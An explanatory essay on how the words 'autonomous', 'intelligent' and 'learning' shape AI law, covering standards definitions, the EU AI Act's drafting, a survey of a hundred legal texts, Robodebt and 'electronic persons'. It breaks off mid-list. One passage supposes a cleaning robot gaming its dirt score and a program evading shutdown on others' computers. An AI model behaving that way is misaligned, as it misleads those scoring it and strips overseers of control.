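# How the words "autonomous", "intelligent" and "learning" shaped the law of artificial intelligence

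## What do "autonomous", "intelligent" and "learning" mean to engineers and to lawyers?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to recognize faces, translate text, steer cars and do other work that once needed a person. Engineers take much of its vocabulary from talk about people, saying that a program learns, a robot is autonomous or a system is intelligent. Over the past decade legislators, standards bodies and judges have taken up the same words, some of which already had a meaning in law. To a lawyer, an autonomous being is somebody who runs their own life and is responsible for it, which is not what sellers mean when they call a robot vacuum cleaner autonomous.

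Legislators can define a word such as "autonomous" however they like in a statute, so the overlap may not matter. But *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 analogies for AI, argues that analogies affect policy at every stage, from the choice of research projects to court rulings. The effect need not be large. The survey cites a 2011 experiment in which participants read about crime described as a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a beast leaned further towards law-and-order policies, but most of those who read about a virus also chose such policies.

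### "Autonomous"

In law and moral philosophy, autonomy is a person's capacity to govern themselves and to answer for their choices. For example, a patient who has listened to the surgeon and considered the odds can refuse an operation, and the surgeon, who may find the refusal foolish, still has to respect it. *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains* (Casanovas and Noriega, 2026) places this idea in a tradition that runs from Aristotle to Kant and Mill. It also quotes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who observed that writers on autonomy agree on little except that it belongs to persons and is desirable. The word therefore partly expresses approval, even when a brochure uses it to describe a car.

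A robot vacuum cleaner crosses the living room, steers around the chair legs and returns to its charger while its owner is at work. It has autonomy in the technical sense because it can carry out a task without human input during the task. Autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree. A cleaner that needs its owner to lift it over every door sill has less autonomy than one that climbs the sills. BSI (2024), the British standards body, defines autonomy in a draft lexicon as a scale of human oversight and control.

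An automated machine, such as a dishwasher, follows its program. "Automated" overlaps in meaning with "autonomous", because plenty of automated things also run without human input. The German research institute bidt, in its glossary entry *Autonomous systems*, gives fire alarms and airbags as examples. According to bidt, autonomous systems differ in that their tasks are so complex that no programmer can write down in advance what the machine should do in every situation. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) draws a similar line between an airplane autopilot that follows fixed rules and a car that drives its passenger to a chosen destination through unpredictable traffic. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) compares five machines (a thermostat, an automatic train shuttle, a chess robot, a soccer robot and a robocar) instead of drawing a single line. It breaks autonomy into perception,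 reflection, goal management, planning and self-adaptation. A thermostat needs almost none of these, while a car in city traffic needs a good deal of each.

Casanovas and Noriega report that in 2016 the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor and the computer scientist Andrea Omicini distinguished a system's independence from its cognitive skill and its internal architecture (whether it adapts, and whether it represents goals at all). A parking-garage barrier is highly independent but has no cognitive skill, while a program that reads X-rays may have great skill but no independence if a doctor signs off every result. Sartor and Omicini warned that such mismatches, which a single adjective hides, can produce malfunctions and liabilities.

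Engineers disagree most sharply over who sets the goal. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), an assembly line fixed both the ends and the means, and "autonomous" at first meant only some freedom over the means, with the ends and the rules still set from outside. But *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), standard 22989 from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, reserves "autonomous" for a system "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" while nobody outside it steers, supervises or steps in. bidt notes that this contradicts several other definitions in which the goal is a given.

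The ISO/IEC definition of "autonomous" is strict enough to serve as a warning against using the word loosely. In the same standard, an "automated" system functions without human intervention under specified conditions, and a "heteronomous" system operates under outside control. By these definitions the vacuum cleaner is automated, and so is most of what companies advertise as autonomous. Even the standard's entry for "AI agent" starts with the word "automated".

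SAE International, an engineering society, rejects the term "autonomous" in *J3016* (2021), its non-binding taxonomy of driving automation and the source of the levels from 0 to 5. It objects first that the term has become vague. Robotics researchers used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but casual use made it a synonym for "automated". This obscured whether a car depends on data or cooperation from outside, in which case SAE would call it "cooperative". SAE accepts that a car that performs every function self-sufficiently may be autonomous. Its second objection is that autonomy in jurisprudence means the capacity for self-governance. In that sense SAE calls the term a "misnomer", since "even the most advanced ADSs [automated driving systems] are not 'self-governing'". It says these systems run on algorithms and otherwise "obey the commands of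 users", although "obey" is itself a word usually applied to people.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, also uses the word "misnomer", but for a different reason. Its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018) defines autonomy as the capacity of human persons to make laws for themselves and choose their own goals, so it is "somewhat of a misnomer to apply the term 'autonomy' to mere artefacts". The group accepts that the technical usage is widespread. SAE wants clear engineering documents, whereas the ethics group is concerned with human dignity. The group concludes from its definition that no machine can have the moral standing of a person and that moral responsibility "cannot be allocated or shifted to 'autonomous' technology".

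What both bodies fear is a slide from one sense to the other, which one can write out as an argument:

1. This car is autonomous.
2. Whoever is autonomous answers for their own choices.
3. Therefore this car answers for its own choices.

Premise 1 is true in the technical sense and premise 2 in the legal and moral sense. No single sense makes both true, so the conclusion does not follow.

That is a good reason for care, but a weaker reason for calling "autonomous" a misnomer. Physicists say that a crane does work, and nobody infers that it has a worker's rights. In a 2016 definition quoted by Casanovas and Noriega, the US Defense Science Board said that no person is truly autonomous in the strict sense either, and preferred to speak of autonomous capabilities. "Automatic" has drawbacks too. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the philosophers' objection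 that engineers blur autonomy and automaticity, but it also accepts that learning algorithms run more independently of their programmers than a coffee machine does. Using only the word "automatic" would hide that difference. Whether the slide in meaning happens in practice, where somebody loses money or freedom because of it, can be settled only by looking at particular laws and cases.

### "Intelligent"

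A teacher who calls a pupil intelligent usually means that the pupil understands things, such as why a proof works or why a joke is funny, and can carry an idea from one subject into another. This is the human-like sense. A route planner that finds the quickest way across town is intelligent in a weaker sense, because it is good at reaching a goal but doesn't need to understand what a town is.

The field's founding document is an August 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon gave "artificial intelligence" its name. They took the problem to be making a machine behave in ways that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". This definition makes no claim about what goes on inside the machine, but the standard for its behavior is human. Alan Turing had taken a similar approach five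 years earlier. As Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a computer could do well in text conversations where a questioner tries to tell machine from human.

The 1955 formula was still in use in 2018, when the European Group on Ethics wrote of tasks that "would require intelligence when carried out by humans". It is a poor legal test because adding up a long column of figures takes intelligence in a human, so a pocket calculator passes. ISO/IEC make no comparison with humans and define an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. That definition arguably covers a spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales. Anyone who drafts a statute on AI has to deal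 with both difficulties.

ISO/IEC at least acknowledge the borrowing. Their introduction lists "intelligent", "learning", "understanding" and "decisions" among the words the standard uses, and adds that "it is not the intention to anthropomorphize AI systems". According to a note to the entry on "knowledge", the term does not imply understanding. Such disclaimers have limited effect, because anthropomorphic language (wording that gives a machine human traits) depends on grammar as well as vocabulary. Freire and colleagues give the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". The verb "says" presents the program as a speaker before anyone has argued that it is one.

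### "Learning"

Machine learning means setting a program's internal numbers by fitting them to data instead of writing every rule by hand. The smallest possible case has one number. This is a much narrower sense of "learning" than the everyday one, in which a child who touches a hot stove avoids stoves afterwards, knows why, and warns her little brother.

Suppose a taxi firm wants to predict how long a trip takes from its distance, and settles for the rule *minutes = w × kilometers*. The only thing to learn is w. The firm has records of three trips: 1 km took 2 minutes, 2 km took 5 minutes, and 3 km took 10 minutes. No value of w fits all three, so the firm looks for the one with the smallest total squared error. If w is 2, the rule predicts 2, 4 and 6 minutes. It misses by 0, 1 and 4, and the squares of the misses add up to 17. If w is 4, the misses are 2, 3 and 2, and the total is 17 again.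 For any w the total is

(w − 2)² + (2w − 5)² + (3w − 10)² = 14w² − 84w + 129,

which is lowest at w = 3, where it comes to 3. The model has now "learned" that a kilometer takes three minutes, and for a trip of 4 km it predicts 12.

School algebra is enough to find the answer for a formula this simple. For larger models, a computer starts from some initial values, works out which small change would lower the error, makes that change and repeats. The models behind chatbots are fitted the same way, though they have billions of internal numbers and a far more complicated formula. People disagree about whether anything like the child's understanding emerges at that scale, and calling the process "learning" does not settle the question.

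It matters a great deal in law when the fitting stops. The firm can fix w at 3 before selling the product, and w then stays at 3 even if a million customers use it. This is training before release. Or the firm can let each copy refit itself in use. Suppose one customer's first trip is 4 km long and takes 18 minutes. Refitting to all four trips gives w = 3.8, and that copy now predicts 15.2 minutes for the same distance. Such change in the internal numbers after sale is continued learning (ISO/IEC call it "continuous learning"). Customers in different towns soon own products with different numbers, none of which the firm has tested.

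A chatbot that refers back to something its user typed ten minutes ago has normally not learned it, though it seems to have from outside. The earlier messages have gone in again as input, like the distance in the taxi rule, and the stored numbers have not changed since release.

### Where a word can sit in the law

Suppose a town council passes a bylaw on robot lawnmowers. Its preamble reads, "Whereas intelligent machines now make decisions in our gardens". The preamble commands nothing, but a judge who is unsure about a later clause may use it to work out the council's purpose. Next, a scope definition settles which systems the law covers: "'autonomous mower' means a mower that cuts grass without a person guiding it". An operative rule then commands, forbids or permits something: "The owner of an autonomous mower shall fence the lawn." If a mower flattens a neighbor's tulips in a town with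 no such bylaw, the lawyers have to argue by analogy, one comparing the mower to a straying goat and the other to a wheelbarrow left on a slope.

One can test whether the word "autonomous" matters in one of these places by replacing it with "automated" and seeing whether anybody's rights or duties change. They do not change in the bylaw, because the definition supplies the word's whole meaning, but they might in the argument about the goat.

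### Four routes from a word to an outcome

One way these words affect the law is by determining which systems it covers. If the council had copied the ISO/IEC definition of "autonomous" into its bylaw, almost no mower on the market would need a fence. A similar oddity appears in a real law, the European Union's 2023 regulation on machinery, which defines autonomous mobile machinery as having a mode in which all its essential safety functions are ensured without the permanent interaction of an operator. bidt notes that, read literally, this definition means a machine stops being "autonomous" once one of those functions is no longer guaranteed. It would be more natural to say that the machine is no longer "safe".

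The words can also influence whether the law classifies a machine as a product, a tool, an agent or a legal person. Classifying it as a product directs attention to its maker and to defects in its design, while classifying it as a tool directs attention to the person using it. "Agent" is easily misunderstood because lawyers and engineers define it differently. To a lawyer, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, as an estate agent may for a seller. To an engineer, an AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools. Freire and colleagues suggest "agentic tool" for a system with some operational autonomy and no moral responsibility, a term that keeps the engineer's meaning and excludes most of the lawyer's. A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights and duties in its own name, such as a human being or a company. Courts face the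 same choice when they consider analogies. The Institute for Law & AI describes copyright suits in which artists called image generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Critics replied that the models store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. The collage analogy supports a finding of infringement, whereas the inspector analogy supports a finding of lawful use.

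Words can also affect who is liable for harm. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for a loss, and it usually depends on fault, which means that somebody intended the harm or was careless. An owner who deliberately sends a mower over the neighbor's flowerbed is at fault, and so is one who leaves the gate open when toddlers are nearby. Carelessness covers only foreseeable harm, the kind a reasonable person in the owner's place could have expected. A stone through a window is foreseeable, but a mower driving onto the main road after a faulty software update probably is not, at least to the owner. Strict liability does not require fault. In many legal systems, the keeper of a tiger pays for the harm it does, however good the cage was, and the maker of a defective product pays without any proof of carelessness, though the victim must still show the defect and the damage. "Autonomous" and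 "learning" can therefore matter most where liability depends on fault, since both words suggest that nobody could have foreseen the harm. bidt concedes that developers may not know exactly what a system has learned, but argues that they can still be negligent in deciding to sell it without adequate grounds for thinking it dependable.

The last way words shape the law, by influencing which issues legislators discuss, is the hardest to trace. The Institute for Law & AI notes that framing AI as a "product" fits it into product safety law and can leave out harms to fundamental rights and risks that arise during development. Vivid words do not guarantee action. The institute says campaigns that focused on gruesome injuries helped bring about bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but the same approach has done less for the campaign against "killer robots".

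One harm that this route may include or exclude is alignment-relevant risk, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend, or escapes their control. A system does not need a mind to pose this risk. If a firm trains a cleaning robot by scoring how little dirt its camera detects, the robot can get a perfect score by parking in front of a clean wall while the floor stays dirty. A program that keeps running on other people's computers after its operators have tried to shut it down has escaped their control. A system that changed its own goal without oversight would be autonomous in the ISO/IEC sense and would also clearly pose alignment-relevant risk. The cleaning robot is not autonomous in that sense, because its goal never changed and the mistake was in how the firm scored it.

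## How do laws define artificial intelligence, and what do the definitions cover?

Words such as "autonomy" and "learning" most often enter binding law through the definition that sets a law's scope, which determines who has duties under it. A firm whose program just meets the definition may have to assess risks and keep records, while a rival with a slightly different program has no duties under that law.

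### A survey of a hundred texts

Paul Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, gathered a hundred laws, regulations, national strategies and international agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and sorted the words in their definitions of AI into themes. Thirty-two of the texts do not define AI, including the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at an AI safety summit in 2023, and China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Some of these omissions are deliberate. UNESCO explained in its recommendation on AI ethics that any single definition would have to change with the technology. Signatories to New Zealand's charter on government algorithms promise to concentrate on whichever algorithms could do serious harm, rather than define AI.

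Of the hundred texts, 54 mention autonomy or decision-making in their definition of AI, 46 mention learning or adapting, and 36 describe AI as imitating some human trait. But 32 of the texts don't define AI. Among the 68 that do, about four-fifths mention autonomy or decision-making, two-thirds mention learning or adapting, and just over half mention human likeness.

Weitzel also found that about a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would cover a cheap calculator, or even a sundial. He gathered the texts from news reports, tracking services, law firms' bulletins, think tanks and his own searches, and does not present them as a complete list. He also coded them all himself, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. That matters little for a count of how many texts mention autonomy, but it matters more for the sundial finding, which depends on how broadly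 one reads words like "machine" and "infer". A judge deciding a real case would probably read them more narrowly than a critic of the drafting.

In the survey, definitions that compare AI with humans also tend to mention learning, but they are less likely to mention outputs, which is the only negative correlation between any two elements. Drafters seem to think of AI either as a mind or as a machine that produces something. Most definitions compare the machine with a human, list programming techniques, or describe a machine that works out from its input what output to give.

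### Likeness to humans

The FUTURE of AI bill, which members of the US Congress introduced in 2017 to set up an advisory committee, included a sliding scale of human-likeness in its definition of AI. *How can AI be legally defined?*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, quotes the bill's rule of thumb that "the more human-like the system within the context of its tasks", the more one can say that it uses AI. Congress never passed the bill, but it reused much of the wording, without the sliding scale, in the defense authorization act of 2018, which told the Pentagon to coordinate its work on AI. That act gives five alternative definitions, and a system has to meet only one. The first comes almost word for word from the bill and covers a system that performs tasks in "varying and unpredictable circumstances" without much human oversight, or that can learn from experience. The others include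 systems "designed to think or act like a human" and techniques that approximate a cognitive task.

Two Asian laws also define AI by reference to human abilities. South Korea's framework act on AI, in force since January 2026, defines it as the electronic realization of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and language understanding. Japan's 2025 act on the promotion of AI covers technology that artificially substitutes for human abilities such as cognition, inference and judgment, and systems that use this technology to turn input into output. The Korean act also has a separate definition of an "AI system", which refers to varying levels of autonomy and adaptability and to inferring results, so the act belongs to two families of definition.

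Freshfields objects to defining AI by comparison with human intelligence, because human intelligence is hard to define and the comparison leaves out the many useful things computers do that people cannot. Weitzel gives the example of ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that imitated a therapist. It looked for keywords and asked anyone who typed "mother" to talk about their family. Its whole script fitted on a page and a half, yet many users believed it was intelligent, including some who knew it was a program. A test of human-likeness therefore includes weak programs that converse pleasantly and can miss powerful ones whose abilities are unlike ours.

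Paul Waller, a researcher at the University of Bradford, attributes the difficulty of defining artificial intelligence to a misreading of the term. The researchers who coined it were naming a field of study, like physics or biology. Later readers took "artificial" as an adjective and "intelligence" as a human attribute, and tried to identify the object that has it. Waller thinks legislators should stop trying to identify such an object and regulate what people do to one another, whatever technology they use.

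How much a vague definition matters depends on the duties attached to it. Japan's act consists mostly of tasks for the government and sets no fines for companies, so courts there will rarely need to decide what "judgment" means. The Korean act imposes duties on companies, but the heavier ones apply to narrower categories such as "high-impact" AI.

### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The European Union has tried all three approaches, and the drafts of its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), a 2024 regulation, show who wanted which words. The European Parliament tried to define "smart robots" in 2017, but the line of definitions leading to the Act begins with the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. In 2018 the Commission described AI as systems that "display intelligent behaviour" by analyzing their environment and taking actions, "with some degree of autonomy", to reach specific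 goals. Its High-Level Expert Group repeated the wording that December. The law firm Freshfields disliked the reference to intelligence but thought "autonomy" might be useful to future legislators.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, left the word "intelligence" out of the definition of an AI system in its May 2019 recommendation. It defined an AI system as a "machine-based system" that can pursue "human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect its surroundings, and operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, suggests that the OECD left out "intelligence" because nobody can say exactly what it means. The US Congress adopted the OECD's wording in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020,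 so US federal law has one definition based on human-like thinking and another that avoids it.

The Commission defined AI differently when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft Article 3(1) covered "software" that was built with at least one technique from an annex and could generate outputs for human-defined objectives. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches (such as expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists), and a third group of statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimization methods. "Autonomy" no longer appeared in the article, only in a recital, a paragraph of the preamble.

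A list lets people classify a program by how its developers made it, without asking whether it thinks. But the third group caused problems because almost any software uses some statistics or searches for something. Trincado Castán reports that critics concluded the annex would cover virtually every computer program, present or future.

When the Commission asked for comments, Intel, IBM and DigitalEurope, a technology industry lobby group, complained that the definition was too broad. Others, including AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, found it too narrow. Supporters of a broad definition argued that a wrong decision hurts the person concerned just as much whichever technique produced it, and some wanted to rename the law a "Software Act". Opponents objected to the cost of compliance. Estimates ranged from about 5,000 to 400,000 euros per company, and although people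 disputed the figures, small firms that make ordinary software would have felt the cost most.

Some who wanted a narrow definition would have covered only machine learning, arguing that unforeseeable behavior and opaque reasoning arise there and not in programs with hand-written rules. Others replied that an expert system can also mislead people, because its explanations are so plausible that users may follow bad advice. A developer can also avoid a law that covers only a closed list of techniques by choosing one that is not on the list.

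The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, responded with a text dated November 25, 2022. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the Council adopted it unanimously in December. The governments deleted the annex and added "autonomy" and "infers" to the draft article. A system now had to operate with "elements of autonomy" and infer "how to achieve a given set of objectives" by machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The governments wanted to exclude ordinary programs by separating AI from "more classical software systems", and made no claim about the nature of machines. The Council's new recitals brought back several of the disputed techniques, including Bayesian estimation and search, so the change was smaller than it looked.

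In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a third definition, closer to the OECD's. It covered machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy" and "explicit or implicit objectives", and it included neither a list of techniques nor the word "infers". The Parliament said it wanted to align the law with the work of international organizations and so make it more certain and more widely acceptable. A draft opinion from its own Legal Affairs Committee had proposed a much narrower definition, limited to machine learning and optimization. Trincado Castán points out that, oddly, the Parliament's recital tied AI to learning, reasoning or modeling, but the article mentioned none of these, so only "autonomy" was left to distinguish AI from other software. He considers that word about as hard to define as "intelligence".

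The OECD revised its definition in November 2023. The new version uses the word "infers" and adds that AI systems vary in their autonomy and in their "adaptiveness after deployment". The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the AI Act the next month, and the final Article 3(1) follows the new OECD text almost clause by clause. Neither side's published position had included "adaptiveness", so the word seems to have come from the OECD text without any EU institution pushing for it.

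The OECD definition mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, which only observes that AI systems vary in both. The EU moved them into the main sentence, which defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" and that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The EU's wording can therefore make them conditions for counting as an AI system.

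### What each word does in the final text

The definition began to apply on February 2, 2025. Four days later, the European Commission published draft guidelines on it, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025). The Commission adopted the final version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), that July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means, but they are the best available evidence of how regulators will read it.

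The Commission treats autonomy as a necessary condition, but almost every system meets it. Only systems that work solely under full manual operation fail. A program is autonomous enough even if a person types in every input, provided that nobody controls the output by hand or specifies it exactly in advance. Weitzel gives the example of someone who wants a picture of a dog to fill a laptop screen and leaves the machine to set more than two million pixels, with no preference about any of them. On that reading a pocket calculator is autonomous too. Replacing "autonomous" with "automated" in Article 3(1) would not change which programs the law covers.

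Weitzel would prefer drafters to require "substantial" autonomy or, better, to name the decision they mean, such as dismissing an employee. Legislators have disagreed about whether to require autonomy. A Canadian bill made it mandatory, while a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 made it optional. If the threshold for autonomy were as low as the Commission's, the two bills would cover nearly the same systems.

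Adaptiveness has even less effect on what the definition covers. Because the article uses "may", the Commission concludes that a system need not learn after release to count as AI, and that continued learning is not decisive. Removing the phrase would therefore leave the law's scope unchanged, whichever reading of it is correct. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the phrase includes a system's memory and its use of earlier messages as context. The AI Act's recital refers to "self-learning capabilities", which better fits a change in the stored numbers. Weitzel still thinks drafters should distinguish systems that stop learning before sale from those that continue, because the latter drift away from what the developer delivered.

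The remaining word, "infers", accounts for nearly everything the definition excludes. In everyday English, a person infers something by reasoning. Weitzel argues that no machine would qualify if the law required conscious reasoning, but that a mercury thermometer would qualify if the law required only that new information be derived from old. A recital is meant to set a standard between these two by requiring something that "transcends basic data processing". Weitzel responds with Alan Turing's proof that a very simple device, which reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, can carry out any computation a computer can. On this argument, all computing is basic data processing, so the recital does not separate AI from other software.

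This objection is clever, but by the same reasoning nobody could distinguish novels from railway timetables, since both consist of letters. The law can classify programs by how they got their rules, separating those whose rules people wrote one by one from those that derived rules from data or worked out conclusions from encoded knowledge. The Commission reads the article roughly that way, since it takes "infers how to generate outputs" to refer mainly to the phase in which developers build the system.

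The definition is weakest in borderline cases. The taxi firm's rule of three minutes per kilometer is machine learning on a tiny scale. But the Commission excludes programs whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could match, while admitting that they may technically count as machine learning, so the taxi rule is probably not AI in law. The Commission also excludes a chess program that looks several moves ahead and scores positions by hand-written rules, but includes an old-fashioned expert system for medical diagnosis, although people wrote its rules too. It offers no single principle for sorting these cases. It does suggest that long-established use is a sign of basic data processing, which would mean that a technique can stop counting as AI after enough years of use. Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, a note for practitioners, finds the definition opaque and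 the guidelines worse.

Even a plain word like "system" can be unclear, and none of the texts that Weitzel reads defines it. Suppose a company uses an AI tool to hire outdoor workers, a use that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and the tool needs a weather app to estimate how many people to take on. It is unclear whether the weather app is part of the same system and so subject to the same rules. This uncertainty comes from the way modern software fits together, not from a metaphor.

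### Whose objectives?

The OECD's 2019 definition and the Commission's 2021 proposal both referred to "human-defined" objectives. Weitzel calls this a mistake, because a rogue system that pursued its own goals would fall outside the definition and so outside the law meant to restrain it. He thinks the later phrase, "explicit or implicit objectives", has the same flaw, since an implicit objective is one that the explicit objective implies. He prefers the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition, which mentions objectives without specifying whose they are.

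Weitzel has a point about the OECD's 2019 wording, though perhaps a smaller one than he thinks. That text covered systems that *can* produce outputs for human-defined objectives, and a system that has gone astray could presumably still do so. The Commission reads the new wording differently from Weitzel. In its view, implicit objectives include goals that can only be deduced from a system's behavior, and they may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. A goal that nobody intended fits that description well. The Commission also distinguishes a system's objectives from its "intended purpose", the use the maker supplies it for, so the two may differ without taking the system outside the law. If the Court of Justice agrees, the removal of "human-defined" closed the gap that worries Weitzel.

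### Did the 2026 reform change the definition?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended many parts of the AI Act but left the definition of "AI system" in Article 3(1) unchanged. Elsewhere in Article 3, it rewrote the definition of "safety component" and added two categories of smaller company. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026.

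An AI system that serves as a safety component of certain products counts as high-risk. Legislators feared that the old wording would cover too many systems, so they excluded those that serve only for convenience, user assistance or performance optimization. That change affects what companies must do, whereas the definition of AI in Article 3(1) often does not. The Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will be subject to no obligations under the AI Act, because its duties apply only to prohibited practices, high-risk uses, a few cases of required transparency and, in a separate chapter, general-purpose AI models.

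### Four programs under three definitions

The families of definitions differ less than their wording suggests, and only in one place. The table applies one definition from each family to four programs. The benefits program pays or refuses an allowance by comparing a claimant's income with limits that officials typed in. The chatbot runs on a language model whose internal numbers stay fixed after release. The recommender suggests films and keeps adjusting to what its users watch.

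| Program | Human likeness: South Korea's definition of "artificial intelligence" | List of techniques: the Commission's proposal of April 2021 | Inference: the AI Act, as the Commission reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arguable. Arithmetic is a human intellectual ability, but not one of the examples. | No. It uses none of the techniques. | No. It follows fixed rules that people wrote. |
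| Rule-based benefits program | Arguable. Refusing a claim looks like "judgment". | Only if it counts as an expert system or another knowledge-based approach. | Probably not. People wrote all the rules, and it only carries them out. |
| Chatbot that no longer learns | Yes. It handles language. | Yes. Its makers used machine learning. | Yes. Adaptiveness is optional. |
| Film recommender that keeps learning | Yes. It learns. | Yes. Its makers used machine learning. | Yes. It also shows adaptiveness. |

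The two lower rows have the same answers throughout, so whether a product keeps learning after sale, which is the difference between the chatbot and the recommender, does not affect whether any of these laws covers it. The only doubtful answers concern the simple programs in the upper rows. Australia's experience with a simple program suggests that this doubt matters, even to a reader who worries mainly about powerful AI.

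### Robodebt

From 2015 the Australian government used an automated scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income for the whole year. The scheme compared the two. Where they did not match and the person could not produce old payslips, it spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual fortnightly earnings.

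Suppose a woman earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job, claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. The tax office records her income for the year as 26,000 dollars. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden 1,000 dollars in every fortnight she was on benefits. The government sends her a bill, and she has to prove it wrong, possibly years later.

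In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action and put the unlawful debts at no less than 1.76 billion Australian dollars, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million of that. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, heard from families who linked suicides to the scheme. In its 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

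This calculation is a division, and no step in it needs learning, inference or anything a person would call intelligence. The Commission's examples of software that is not AI include programs that compute an average from a survey and programs that always predict the historical average. A European copy of Robodebt would therefore probably fall outside the AI Act, even though the act classes AI systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. The 2021 proposal might have covered it, if a mean counts as a "statistical approach", the part of the annex that critics objected to most.

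Robodebt is the best case for a broad definition, but it is not conclusive. Its central defect was that Australian social security law did not allow officials to treat an average as proof of what someone had earned. Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the idea would need new legislation, and officials who ignored that advice might equally have filled in an AI risk assessment and continued. Ordinary administrative law did bring the scheme down, after the Federal Court declared one woman's debt invalid in November 2019. But by then it had been running for four years, and a duty to check the method before using it could have stopped it much sooner.

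A legislator can regulate automated decisions without defining intelligence. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments that automate decisions about people, whether or not the program learns. Trincado Castán notes that it covers far less than the AI Act because it does not apply to private companies. But a welfare department that used simple division to decide who owed it money would be the kind of body it addresses.

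## Why did the European Parliament raise the idea of "electronic persons", and what became of it?

The European Parliament's attempt to define "smart robots" in 2017 was a small part of a larger request about who should pay when a robot does damage. The Parliament cannot propose most EU laws itself. It can ask the European Commission to propose one, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). On February 16, 2017, the Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the Commission for a directive on robots and listed options to study before drafting it. One option, in paragraph 59(f), was to eventually make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

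The members of Parliament had in mind something like a company, which is a legal person and can pay damages in its own name, though nobody thinks it has feelings. They claimed only that a robot's victim might one day have nobody to sue, not that robots are conscious.

### The responsibility gap

That worry was older than the resolution. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias started from the usual practice of holding a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. He argued that neither can predict, even in principle, how a machine that learns will behave, so neither can be responsible or liable for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which a machine sometimes does harm and no human can fairly answer for it.

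The argument is weak where it infers that people cannot be liable for what they could not predict. A dog's owner cannot predict which child the dog will bite, but she can predict that a badly trained dog may bite somebody, and many legal systems hold her strictly liable. Matthias treated moral responsibility and legal liability together, but the law can make someone pay compensation even when nobody is to blame. Some philosophers doubt that there is even a gap in blame, because so many people contribute to an AI system that the problem is choosing among them. Santoni de Sio (2021) discusses Matthias's problem alongside "meaningful human control", the idea that people should keep enough control over a system to answer for what it does.

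EU-funded robotics projects helped bring the question to Brussels. In 2012 euRobotics, a network of engineers and lawyers, published a suggested green paper on the legal issues of robotics, which discussed a special legal status for robots among other possibilities. The RoboLaw consortium followed with guidelines in 2014. In January 2015 the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group, and Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg, became the rapporteur, the member who drafts the text. Neither her draft nor the adopted resolution mentions Matthias, so the documents don't prove that the idea came from him, but their reasoning is very close to his.

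### The argument in the recitals

The case for electronic persons lies scattered through the resolution's recitals on liability. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. Some robots can learn from experience and take "quasi-independent decisions", which makes them more like agents (recital Z).
2. A robot's autonomy is its ability to take decisions and carry them out without external control or influence. This autonomy is "of a purely technological nature" and comes in degrees (AA).
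3. The more autonomous a robot is, the less one can regard it as a simple tool of its maker, owner or user (AB).
4. Where a robot takes autonomous decisions, the traditional rules will not identify who must pay (AF). Robots that learn from their own experience will also act in unforeseeable ways, which existing law does not adequately cover (AI).
5. The law may therefore need a new category (AC), and the Commission should consider electronic persons (paragraph 59(f)).

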